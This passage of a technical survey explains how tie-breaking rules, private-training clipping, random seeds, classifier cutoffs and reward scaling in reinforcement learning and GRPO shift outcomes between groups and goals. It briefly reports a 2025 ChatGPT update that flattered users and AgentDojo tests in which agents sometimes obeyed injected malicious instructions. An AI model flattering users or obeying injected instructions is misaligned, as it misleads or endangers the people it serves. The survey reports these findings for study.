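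Shuffling the software's input did almost as well, although the designed lottery shifted another 2.7% of the matches toward the pairs with the lowest chances. When Chang and colleagues simulated 25 months of arrivals with two-way swaps, all three methods matched about 1,243 pairs. The average wait among matched patients was 3.71 months with ordinary software, 3.53 with shuffling and 3.52 with the lottery.

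### Twitter's image cropping

A slight difference in scores can have the same all-or-nothing effect as an arbitrary tie-break. Twitter used to crop photos automatically for previews. A model predicted how strongly each point in a photo would attract people's gaze, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. If one face scored 0.51 and another 0.49, the software cropped around the first face every time, even when thousands of people shared the photo.

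Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, call this effect "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. In one group photo of AI researchers, the top and bottom halves scored almost the same, but cropping around the second-best point would have moved the preview from the bottom half to the top. Even an exact tie would not have helped the people left out, because a fixed tie-breaking rule would pick the same point every time.

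After users complained that the crops favored lighter-skinned people, Yee and colleagues at Twitter placed photos of celebrities side by side, using 10,000 random pairs for each comparison, and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point. When white women were paired with Black men, the point fell on the woman 63.5% of the time, with a margin of error of one percentage point. *Twitter finds its AI tends to crop out Black people, men* (Dave, 2021) reported that, across all the comparisons, the departure from equal treatment was 8% in favor of women and 4% in favor of white people.

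Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* describes an earlier test by the company that had found no racial or gender bias. The test used only 200 pairs per comparison, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it could easily have missed a four-point gap.

These figures don't show how much of the gap came from the model's scores and how much from always taking the top point. Yee and colleagues left that measurement for later work. The racial gap also depended on how they combined the photos. When they scored each photo separately and then compared the highest scores, the model favored Black men over white men. They suspect that lighter skin stood out more against the mostly dark backgrounds of the joined photos, but call this explanation speculative.

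### Choosing a remedy

Random tie-breaking is usually the easiest fix. Demeulemeester and colleagues describe a version for optimization problems that puts people in a random order and gives each person in turn a place if some optimal solution still allows it. This takes about as long as finding a single solution. The order has to be new each time, and a program that reuses the same random seed on the same list will produce the same order. Someone should also record the draw, because otherwise an official could repeat it until it favors a particular person.

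Random selection works poorly in some products. Yee and colleagues considered choosing Twitter's crop at random, with higher-scoring points more likely to win, but the same photo could then look different from one post to the next. Averaging the best points may center the crop on the empty space between two faces. They recommended giving users control instead. In May 2021 Twitter stopped cropping photos with the model and began showing most of them whole.

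Reporting the average over all tie-breaks prevents a lucky row order from making a system look better than it is. Gulati and Wunder also use this average for their review budgets. It can't determine who receives a kidney, because a kidney can't be divided between patients. But an exchange could calculate each patient's chance of a match before the draw, which would reveal the patients who have almost no chance.

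An openly chosen rule can put the tied places to use. In the driving study, so few frames mattered to the braking controller that places were left over. In a version of the test that gave correctly detected objects their true positions, filling those places with the frames most useful to the path planner captured 93% of the planner's possible gain without making the braking controller perform any worse. This seems clearly better than a lottery. But in a kidney exchange, raising one patient's chance lowers another's, so it matters much more who writes the rule. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their survey scores in a real exchange and would want patients, donors and doctors to help set them.

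### Is a lottery neutral?

Using a lottery to choose among the twenty tied scholarship students would avoid nearly all of these value judgments, because a simple draw gives them equal chances. The college would still have decided that nothing else about them, such as financial need, should break the tie.

Lotteries become harder to call neutral when one person's place depends on another's. If the school with the twins draws one of its four possible solutions with equal probability, each twin has a 75% chance of a place and each of the other applicants has a 50% chance. If it gives the solution without the twins a 40% chance and each of the others 20%, all five applicants have a 60% chance. The school has to decide whether to give every solution or every child the same chance.

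Sometimes equal chances are impossible. In another example from Demeulemeester and colleagues, with names added, the optimal solutions are to select Ann alone, Bob with Carol, or Bob with Dan. Bob is selected whenever Ann isn't, so they can have equal chances only if each has 50%. Carol and Dan would then have to split Bob's 50%. *Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems* (2023) notes that kidney patients with certain blood types are more likely to get a match because more donors are compatible with them.

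School lotteries involve another trade-off. About 8,000 pupils a year start secondary school in Amsterdam, and about 12.5% miss their first choice, according to Dialogic's *Central allocation and matching 2017* (2017). In 2015 each pupil got a separate lottery number for every school. The city switched to one number for all schools in 2016 (Gautier, de Haan and colleagues, *Eerste analyse matching en loting vo Amsterdam 2016*, 2016). The economist Bas van der Klaauw and co-authors compared the two systems and found that a single number puts more pupils in their first choice, while separate numbers put more in their top two, top three and so on. A pupil with a bad single number is at a disadvantage at every school. Separate numbers make this less likely, but they can leave two pupils each preferring the other's place, which caused an outcry among parents in 2015.

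The choice of lottery is easier for two-way kidney swaps. Chang and colleagues explain that the usual measures of fairness all favor the same lottery if the exchange considers only plans with the most transplants. The measures can disagree if plans with fewer transplants are allowed. Suppose pair B can either swap with pair A or join a three-way exchange with C and D. Maximizing transplants means always choosing the three-way exchange, which leaves A with no chance. Maximizing the lowest chance any pair has means flipping a coin, and maximizing the product of everyone's chances means choosing the three-way exchange two times out of three. The coin flip gives A a 50% chance but lowers the average number of transplants from 3 to 2.5.

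## Experiments on classifiers: clipping, random seeds and default hyperparameters

Training settings help determine the scores a model produces, whereas tie-breaking rules act on those scores afterward. Researchers can measure a setting's effect by training the same classifier many times and varying only that setting. Any consistent difference between the runs must then come from the setting. Such an experiment can't show that a deployed system behaved the same way, because the system's developer may have used different data, a different model or a different value of the setting.

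### How clipping shifts influence between groups

Clipping matters most in private training, which gives the people in the training data the same kind of guarantee as the census's ε. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Measure the length, or norm, of each gradient. If it exceeds a limit C, shrink the gradient to length C without changing its direction.
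3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Adjust the model's parameters slightly, using the noisy average.

Clipping limits how much any one person's data can change the model, so a known amount of noise is enough to hide whether that data was included.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and a batch contains 90 majority examples with gradients of norm 0.5 and 10 minority examples with gradients of norm 5. Suppose also that the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions. Before clipping, the majority's norms add up to 45 and the minority's to 50, so the minority has 53% of the total and the model moves slightly in its direction. Clipping leaves the majority's gradients unchanged but reduces each minority gradient to norm 1. The minority's total falls to 10, or 18% of the new total, and the model moves in the majority's direction.

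Clipping therefore reduced the influence of the group that the model fitted worst. Raising C to 5 would restore the original balance but make the noise five times larger. If the noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of 0.8 times C, as in some of the experiments below, it would rise to 4, close to the minority's net advantage of 5. Lowering C reduces the noise for everyone but biases training toward people with small gradients.

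### Who loses accuracy

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) first showed the effect in trained models. They trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They also trained a sentiment classifier on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. All the models learned the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly, but the private ones did much worse on the African-American English tweets. The tweet result is somewhat artificial, because they made the task easier by adding emojis to about 90% of the tweets, chosen according to each tweet's sentiment and dialect.

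Their most detailed figures come from an experiment on handwritten digits, which cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s, while private training reached 77% and 98%. Clipping alone and noise alone each gave 93% on 8s. Combining them lowered accuracy on 8s much more because a batch of 256 images contained only two or three of them, and their clipped gradients were too small to overcome the noise.

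Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the digit experiment with the same clipping bound, noise level and batch size. This time the 8s lost 68 percentage points instead of 20. One setting that differed was the step size, which was 0.01 instead of 0.05. That probably explains much of the gap, since the 8s learn slowest and suffer most when training is slow. Xu and colleagues then raised C while keeping the privacy guarantee the same:

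| Clipping bound | Accuracy lost, all digits (points) | Lost on 2s | Lost on 8s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Separate bound for each digit | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Choosing a bound of 5 over 1 hardly requires a value judgment, because 5 improves the results for both digits and overall. Choosing between the last two rows does require one, because a single bound of 5 gives slightly better overall accuracy, while separate bounds give almost seven points higher accuracy on the 8s. A developer who compared only the overall figures would choose the single bound and might never notice the lower accuracy on the 8s.

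The group that loses the most accuracy isn't always a minority. Xu and colleagues also predicted incomes in Adult, an American census dataset with about twice as many men as women. Private training lowered accuracy by 7.4 points for men and 2.8 for women. In a Dutch census dataset with nearly equal numbers of each, men lost 15.3 points and women 4.7. When Xu and colleagues removed two thirds of the women from the Dutch dataset, the result reversed, and women lost 24.0 points and men 8.6. They concluded that the direct cause is large gradients, which can come from having few examples or from examples that are hard to fit.

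### Fixes and what they equalize

The separate bounds in the table come from a method that Xu and colleagues designed. It starts from a base bound C₀ and counts how many gradients exceed it, adding noise to the counts to protect privacy. Group k then gets the bound

Cₖ = C₀ × (1 + share of group k's gradients above C₀ / share of all gradients above C₀).

In the batch of 100 examples, only the minority's gradients exceed 1, and they make up 10% of all gradients. Ignoring the noise in the counts, the minority's bound becomes 1 × (1 + 100%/10%) = 11 and the majority's stays at 1. No gradient gets clipped, so the minority regains its 53% of the pull.

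This fix makes the groups' accuracy losses more equal by making their privacy less equal. The noise has to be large enough for the highest bound, so the majority, whose gradients can't exceed 1, gets a stronger guarantee than the minority, though everyone still has at least the promised protection. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) instead uses separate bounds to even out privacy risks, with stricter clipping for groups that contribute more to the overall gradient. The two methods can therefore push a group's bound in opposite directions, and a developer who wants "fair" clipping has to decide whether accuracy or privacy should be more equal.

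Both methods also require knowing which group each person belongs to. Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, proposed a method that doesn't require this. They distinguish two errors that clipping introduces. It makes the average gradient shorter, which a developer can correct with larger steps, and it can also make the gradient point the wrong way, as happened in the batch of 100. They trained digit classifiers without noise, one with only the length errors and another with only the direction errors. Accuracy on the scarce 8s was 93.5% with length errors and 84.1% with direction errors.

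The proposed solution is to shrink all gradients by the same factor. Dividing by five in the example gives the majority a total pull of 9 and the minority 10, so the minority keeps its 53%. But the net pull is now only 1, little more than the noise. The method still did well on a task of classifying celebrities' gender from photos, where accuracy for people wearing glasses was 89.7% with ordinary training, 74.0% with standard private training and 84.5% with the new method.

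The factor depends on an upper limit for the gradients, which the method adjusts during training. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* that this automatic adjustment can bring the problem back. As the model learns the majority's examples, their gradients shrink, so the method lowers the limit, which reduces the influence of people whose gradients are still large.

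Zhao and colleagues illustrate this by estimating an average when 60% of the data points are near 0 and 40% are near 1. Without clipping, each point pulls the estimate toward itself in proportion to its distance. With 100 points, the pulls balance at the true average of 0.4, because 60 × 0.4 = 40 × 0.6. With a tiny clipping bound, every point pulls equally hard, so the 60 points near 0 outweigh the 40 near 1, and the estimate moves to the majority's value of 0.

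Zhao and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the clipping bound. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst-recognized class by more than 10 points compared with adaptive clipping without a minimum, and by 5 points compared with a constant bound. One dataset had equal numbers of images in every class, and its classes most at risk were shirts, coats and pullovers, which look alike. Someone has to choose the minimum too, although Zhao and colleagues report that 0.1 came close to the best result in all their tests.

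### Does better tuning solve the problem?

Developers often train the private model with hyperparameters tuned for an ordinary one. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that this habit was the main cause of the unequal losses. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on six datasets, with up to 384 combinations of settings for each.

With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups in four of the six datasets. Tuning the private model directly improved overall accuracy in all six and narrowed the gap in three, but it removed the extra gap completely in only one. So tuning seems worth doing, but it doesn't reliably protect the group that loses most. It also uses up some privacy, because the chosen settings can reveal something about the data.

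Demelius and colleagues also found that whether private training widens the gap between groups depends on the performance measure. For Adult, it widened the gap in accuracy but not in two other common measures. For a dataset on employment, with groups defined by difficulty seeing, it widened the gap in those two measures but not in accuracy. The equal-scaling method from 2022 narrowed the accuracy gap in two datasets with reused settings and in two with tuned settings, but only one dataset was in both pairs. The method rarely made things worse, so it is a reasonable option, but it does not reliably narrow the gap.

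A theoretical result helps explain why the harm varies so much. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) prove an upper limit on the error that privacy noise causes for each group in a small neural network. The limit is inversely proportional to the group's share of the training data and to the strength of its distinguishing features relative to the noise. Other things being equal, the limit for a group with 1% of the data is ten times as high as for one with 10%. Unusual members of a well-represented class are also at risk, because their features are weaker or rarer. The proof concerns simplified data, and a high limit doesn't mean that the actual error is high, but the result is consistent with the experiments in which group size only partly explained the differences in harm.

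### Random seeds and the order of the data

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices. In training, these include the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Changing the seed can change how the resulting model treats different groups, even though nobody has a moral reason to prefer one seed to another.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, tested the two sources of randomness separately. They trained small networks to predict from American survey data whether a person earns at least $50,000. They measured unfairness as the gap between women and men in true positive and false positive rates. They did 50 runs with different starting parameters and the same data order, then 50 with the same starting parameters and different data orders.

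Almost all of the variation came from the data order. Unfairness had an average correlation of 0.94 between runs with the same data order, compared with 0.04 between runs that shared only their starting parameters. The results were similar in two other datasets. Overall performance varied much less than the fairness gap, so a developer watching only overall performance would have seen little difference between the seeds.

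Women with high incomes, the least common group in the data, had the least stable predictions. The share of these women whose prediction changed at least once between the 100th pass through the data and later ones was almost twice that of any other group. The examples a model had seen most recently influenced it most. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more pass on all the same data, with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women placed at the end. This reduced the gap about as much as established methods for reducing bias. Placing three low-earning women for every high-earning one at the end widened the gap while keeping overall accuracy about the same.

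A developer could therefore make a model less fair without altering any records, and an auditor who checked only the dataset would find nothing wrong. The choice of when to stop training is also a value choice, because the fairness gap changed considerably from one pass to the next, long after accuracy had settled. Stopping one pass earlier could produce a model with a noticeably different gap. The spread of gaps across the later passes of a single run closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs, so developers can estimate how much the gap depends on chance without training hundreds of models.

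A method for reducing bias can also look effective by chance. Ganesh and colleagues describe earlier work by Amir and colleagues, who re-tested such methods on models of clinical text and found no statistically significant improvement once they accounted for randomness in training.

Hardware could have similar effects, because different chips may add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, in short training runs, slightly changing a single starting parameter produced networks that disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions. The change was deliberate and the figure covers all predictions, so it doesn't measure how a change of chip would affect any particular group. But it suggests that fixing the seed may not be enough to reproduce a model's individual decisions if anything else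 alters the arithmetic.

Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely, may reduce the effect of data order. One form, dropout, randomly switches off part of the network during training. When Ganesh and colleagues raised the dropout rate from zero to 30%, the correlation between runs with the same data order fell from 0.94 to 0.80. They take this as a sign that regularization somewhat weakens the effect of the order. But dropout is itself random, so the added randomness alone could have lowered the correlation, and the drop doesn't show that the fairness gap became more stable.

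### Replacing the default cutoff

Many classifiers output a probability and answer "yes" when it exceeds 0.5. Even with calibrated probabilities, that cutoff can give badly wrong totals. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives each of 100 sentences a 0.3 probability of appealing to security. About 30 of them do, but a cutoff of 0.5 counts none and a cutoff of 0.25 counts all 100.

In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) measured this problem in a classifier that detects 19 values, such as security and achievement, in news articles and party manifestos. They compared its counts with expert labels for 14,569 sentences. The benchmark score for this task is macro-F1, which balances missed and false labels for each value, then averages across values.

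| Cutoff | Macro-F1 | Value mentions found, compared with the experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default of 0.5 | 0.284 | 39% too few |
| Tuned for the best macro-F1 | 0.335 | 28% too many |
| Set separately for each value to match how often experts used it | 0.336 | within about 1% |

Macro-F1 is a reason to abandon the default, but not to choose between the other two rules. Tuning for it leads to overcounting because F1 does not count sentences that the classifier correctly leaves unlabeled, so labeling generously raises the score when a value is rare.

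The cutoff also changes comparisons between groups. The experts found Stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty, in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, a difference of 4.8 points. With the cutoff tuned for macro-F1, the difference grows to 8.5 points. A researcher could conclude that politicians appeal to novelty far more than journalists do, when much of the difference came from the choice of cutoff.

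A classifier can get the overall frequency of a value nearly right and still get the difference between groups wrong. In an example from Yeste and Rosso, a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. The classifier finds half of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences. It therefore flags 11.3% of manifesto sentences (7% correctly and 4.3% wrongly) and 7.7% of news sentences (3% correctly and 4.7% wrongly). The average of the two rates is 9.5%, close to the true 10%, but the difference between them is 3.6 points instead of 8.

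Yeste and Rosso found a similar problem when they compared texts by their original language. The cutoffs that got the overall total right missed individual languages' totals by 16.5% on average, and by as much as 45%. They also shrank the differences between languages by about 40%. Part of this may reflect the experts rather than the texts, because a separate team labeled each language and the teams had different habits. Correcting each language's estimate with its own labeled documents, about 58 per language, raised the share of clear differences detected between languages from 49% to 86%.

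## Experiments on reward scaling, normalization and clipping in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its actions, so rescaling those scores can change what the system learns to do. Researchers training programs to play video games encountered this problem more than a decade ago.

### Reward clipping in Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a program that learned seven Atari games with the same settings. Scores vary greatly from game to game, and large rewards cause large changes to the model, so a step size that suits one game may ruin training on another. The researchers therefore clipped the rewards during training, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. They acknowledged that this could hurt the program's play, since it could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

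Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. Suppose the player has time either to catch a 1,600-point ghost or to eat three pellets. The ghost is worth over 20 times as much as the three pellets, but after each reward is clipped to 1, the pellets are worth 3 in total and the ghost 1. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every nonzero reward is larger than one, a program trained on clipped rewards maximizes the number of times it scores instead of its total score.

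Removing reward clipping alone didn't work, because typical gradient sizes then varied between games by a factor of more than a million. Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art, which tracks the average and spread of the values the program is learning to predict and uses them to rescale those values. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art also adjusts the model's last layer so that its predictions stay the same when converted back to game points. With Pop-Art, typical gradient sizes in 95% of the games were within a factor of 100 of each other.

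Over 57 games, the program with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped one in 32. The median difference in score was only +0.4%, although large gains in some games pulled the mean up to +34%, and the style of play sometimes changed completely. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped program treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the new one hunted ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the new program went straight for the mothership, which earns many points and ends the level. The clipped program shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the new program lost because another setting, the discount factor, made both programs ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. (The experiment also removed a separate clip on prediction errors, so the reward clip may not explain every difference.)

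A setting that the researchers introduced for numerical stability had changed the program's goal, so that it undervalued ghosts. This harmed nobody, but a developer who looked only at the median difference in score would hardly have noticed the change. Some defaults still have this effect. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that two of four popular software libraries treat losing one life as the end of the game during training by default, while the other two do not. Castro found that this choice can change results considerably.

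### Why equal weights can be unequal

Developers usually want a language model's answers to have several qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. The simplest method is to score each quality separately, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. A score's influence also depends on how much it varies among the answers being compared, so the weights alone don't show how much each quality matters.

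Suppose a helpfulness reward and a safety reward are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 1, but among the answers to a prompt, the helpfulness reward has a standard deviation of 2.0 and the safety reward has one of 0.1. A typical difference in helpfulness then moves the total 20 times as much as a typical difference in safety. If both rewards are normally distributed and one answer is more helpful while the other is safer, the safer one gets the higher total only about 3% of the time. Someone who read only the published weights would wrongly think the two rewards had equal influence, which would require a safety weight of 20.

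Adding another reward can also dilute the existing ones, which is part of OpenAI's explanation for the 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users.

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with two rewards whose spreads differed. One reward predicted how much people would like a picture, and the other measured how many of the prompt's requirements the picture met. They report that the reward with the larger spread dominates a weighted sum, which makes the weights extremely hard to tune. Training the model FLUX.1-dev only for appeal lowered its prompt-following score by 1.1%, and training it only to follow the prompt lowered its appeal score by 2.5%. When they rescaled both rewards to the same spread before adding them, appeal rose by 3.5% and prompt-following by 10.5%.

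### When meeting two criteria earns no more than meeting one

The rescaling method that Ban and colleagues used comes from work on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular way to train language models. GRPO has the model answer each prompt several times, scores every answer, and compares the scores within that group. Each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

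advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where Rᵢ is the answer's total reward. Dividing by the standard deviation does nothing for the safety reward in the example above, because it shrinks both rewards by the same factor.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *GDPO* that normalizing total rewards within each prompt can also give an answer that meets two criteria no more encouragement than one that meets only one. Suppose each criterion is worth 0 or 1 and the model gives two answers per prompt. If the first answer meets neither criterion and the second meets one, the totals are (0, 1), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7071 (dividing by n − 1, as they do). This gives advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071. If, for another prompt, the second answer meets both criteria, the totals are (0, 2), the mean is 1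 and the standard deviation is 1.4142, so the advantages are the same.

This happens only between groups. If answers with totals of 0, 1 and 2 appear in the same group, the answer with 2 still gets the largest advantage.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Totals of (0, 1) still give advantages of ±0.7071, but totals of (0, 2) now give ±1.4142. A final step rescales the advantages across the training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

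GDPO doesn't always separate answers with the same total reward. If two answers in a group of three meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second, the two normalized rewards cancel exactly when weighted equally. All three answers still get an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would preserve the difference in this case.

They tested GDPO on several tasks. In one, models learned to solve math problems under a length limit, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the results were:

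| Model | Before training: correct (over the limit) | GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

For all three models, GDPO gave higher accuracy and fewer overlong answers than GRPO, but even with GDPO, training for shorter answers left the models slightly less accurate than before. Across the three models and five math benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. GDPO was more accurate in ten, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one.

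In a second task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools in a required format. With GRPO, it averaged 30.2% accuracy and followed the format 76.3% of the time, compared with 32.8% and 80.7% with GDPO. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which lets (0, 1) and (0, 2) give different advantages. Accuracy was similar (29.3%), but the model never produced the correct format. The relative size of the two rewards was the same as in ordinary GRPO, so unequal weights can't fully explain the difference in how often the model followed the format.

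Normalizing each reward separately gives every reward the same spread, which makes a stated weight easier to interpret. But it is also a choice to value one standard deviation of safety the same as one standard deviation of helpfulness on every prompt. If all the answers to a recipe question are almost equally safe, GDPO magnifies the tiny differences between their safety scores until they count as much as the differences in helpfulness.

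Another problem appears when every answer in a group gets the same main reward. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. A secondary reward, such as one for brevity, then determines the whole update, so training may encourage a wrong answer just because it is short. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which trains models for both accuracy and speed, combines separate normalization with a filter that discards a prompt unless at least one answer is correct.

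### The correlation-based variant

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a different denominator. The variance of a total reward is the sum of the variances of its parts plus their covariances, so parts with a large spread dominate it. In the paper's example with three rewards, one reward's variance makes up 91% of the sum. CorrGRPO replaces every covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, and divides the total by the square root of the sum of these correlations.

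This leaves the total itself unchanged, as the paper states. It changes the size of the whole group's update but not which answers the update favors. With the helpfulness and safety rewards above, the denominator changes from about 2.0 to 1.4, and helpfulness still counts 20 times as much. It also doesn't solve the GDPO paper's problem. For (0, 1), only one reward varies, so the denominator is 1 and the advantages are ±0.5. For (0, 2), the two rewards are perfectly correlated, so the denominator is √4 = 2 and the advantages are again ±0.5.

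Even so, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more of a set of programming problems after training with CorrGRPO (24.1%) than with GDPO (16.2%) or GRPO (15.8%). A smaller share of its programs ran without crashing with CorrGRPO (80.7%) than with GRPO (85.5%). The training reward gave points both for solving the problem and for running without crashing, so changing the denominator shifted the balance between them.

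Something similar happened in tests of AI agents that have to finish a task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. The reward gave equal weight to finishing the task and resisting the attack. On 390 attacked tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, switching from GRPO to CorrGRPO raised the number of tasks Qwen2.5-7B finished from 312 to 324, but it also raised the number of successful attacks from one to five. For Qwen3-8B, both counts fell, from 301 to 293 finished tasks and from eight to six successful attacks. These differences are small, and on a second benchmark CorrGRPO roughly halved the attack success rate for both models. But a company that cares much more about attacks than unfinished tasks would want to see both counts before choosing a denominator, even though the choice doesn't look like a security decision.

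### Rules instead of weights

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight changes behavior. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Halving the length weight changed the share of overlong AIME answers by only 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and 0.6 with GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the weight fell to 0.25. They attribute this to staying short being much easier than being right, so the model learns it first almost regardless of the weight.

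Giving the length reward only to correct answers produced better results. With GDPO, the 7B model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, which is higher than before training, but overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this rule, lowering the length weight steadily produced more long answers, as expected.

Meta used a similar rule for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023. One reward model scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and another scored its safety on the same scale. Training used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and used the helpfulness score otherwise. A high helpfulness score therefore couldn't make up for a safety score of 0.1, though it could have under a weighted sum.

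With a fixed cutoff, a small improvement in safety can also raise an answer's reward sharply or even lower it. Raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 changes the reward from 0.14 to 0.9 if the answer's helpfulness score is 0.9, but from 0.14 to 0.05 if its helpfulness score is 0.05.

Meta's paper also reported that, on a safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it. Training would therefore have scored many unsafe answers to untagged prompts on helpfulness alone. Because Meta published the rule, the cutoff and the error rates, people can debate whether this was the right balance.

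### Which problems get the most attention

Even when the only reward is for correctness, GRPO's formula gives some problems and answers more weight than others. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified two ways it does this.

One comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers to a problem are right or nearly all are wrong. Dividing by a small number gives such problems more weight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the effect exactly. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is

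σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The size of the update is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, if the algorithm divides by σ, and to σ² if it doesn't. For eight answers, σ is 0.5 if four are correct and 0.33 if only one is. Other things being equal, a hard problem with one correct answer therefore gets an update 66% as large as a problem with four if the algorithm divides by σ, and 44% as large if it doesn't.

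*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, says the bias gives very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones. When only one of eight answers is correct, that answer does get a larger advantage, 2.6 compared with 1 for a correct answer to an evenly split prompt. But the other seven get small advantages, and the evenly split prompt still has the largest update overall.

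Bay and Yearick applied their formula to 215,608 math problems with known success rates. Very easy and very hard problems supplied 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. Training without the division optimizes the average success rate, so a gain of four percentage points counts the same at any starting rate. With the division and large groups, a gain from 1% to 5% counts about three times as much as one from 48% to 52%.

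*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a bias and proposes a version without it, Dr. GRPO. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer wants. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. If the hard prompts were requests in a language the model handles badly, speakers of that language would have reason to prefer GRPO.

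The number of answers per prompt also matters, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a problem needs 69 answers to produce 95% of the update that a very large group would produce, while a problem the model solves half the time needs 11. They note that developers usually set the group size to 8 or 16 by convention.

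### Why wrong answers get longer

The other choice is to divide each answer's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, short ones get more encouragement per token.

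DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that GRPO's division by answer length may have contributed. In its experiments with a small model, answers kept getting longer under GRPO even when rewards had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO, which also removes the length division, limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter.

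The researchers then examined five popular open-source programs for PPO, an older training method, and found that all five divide by length, although PPO's published formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from the first stage of training, where it is harmless because every text has the same fixed length.

Other studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its importance. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of right and wrong training examples with the corrected formula and found the same performance trends. So the length division probably wastes users' time and money on rambling wrong answers, but there is less reason to think it changes which answers are correct.

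### Clipping the policy update

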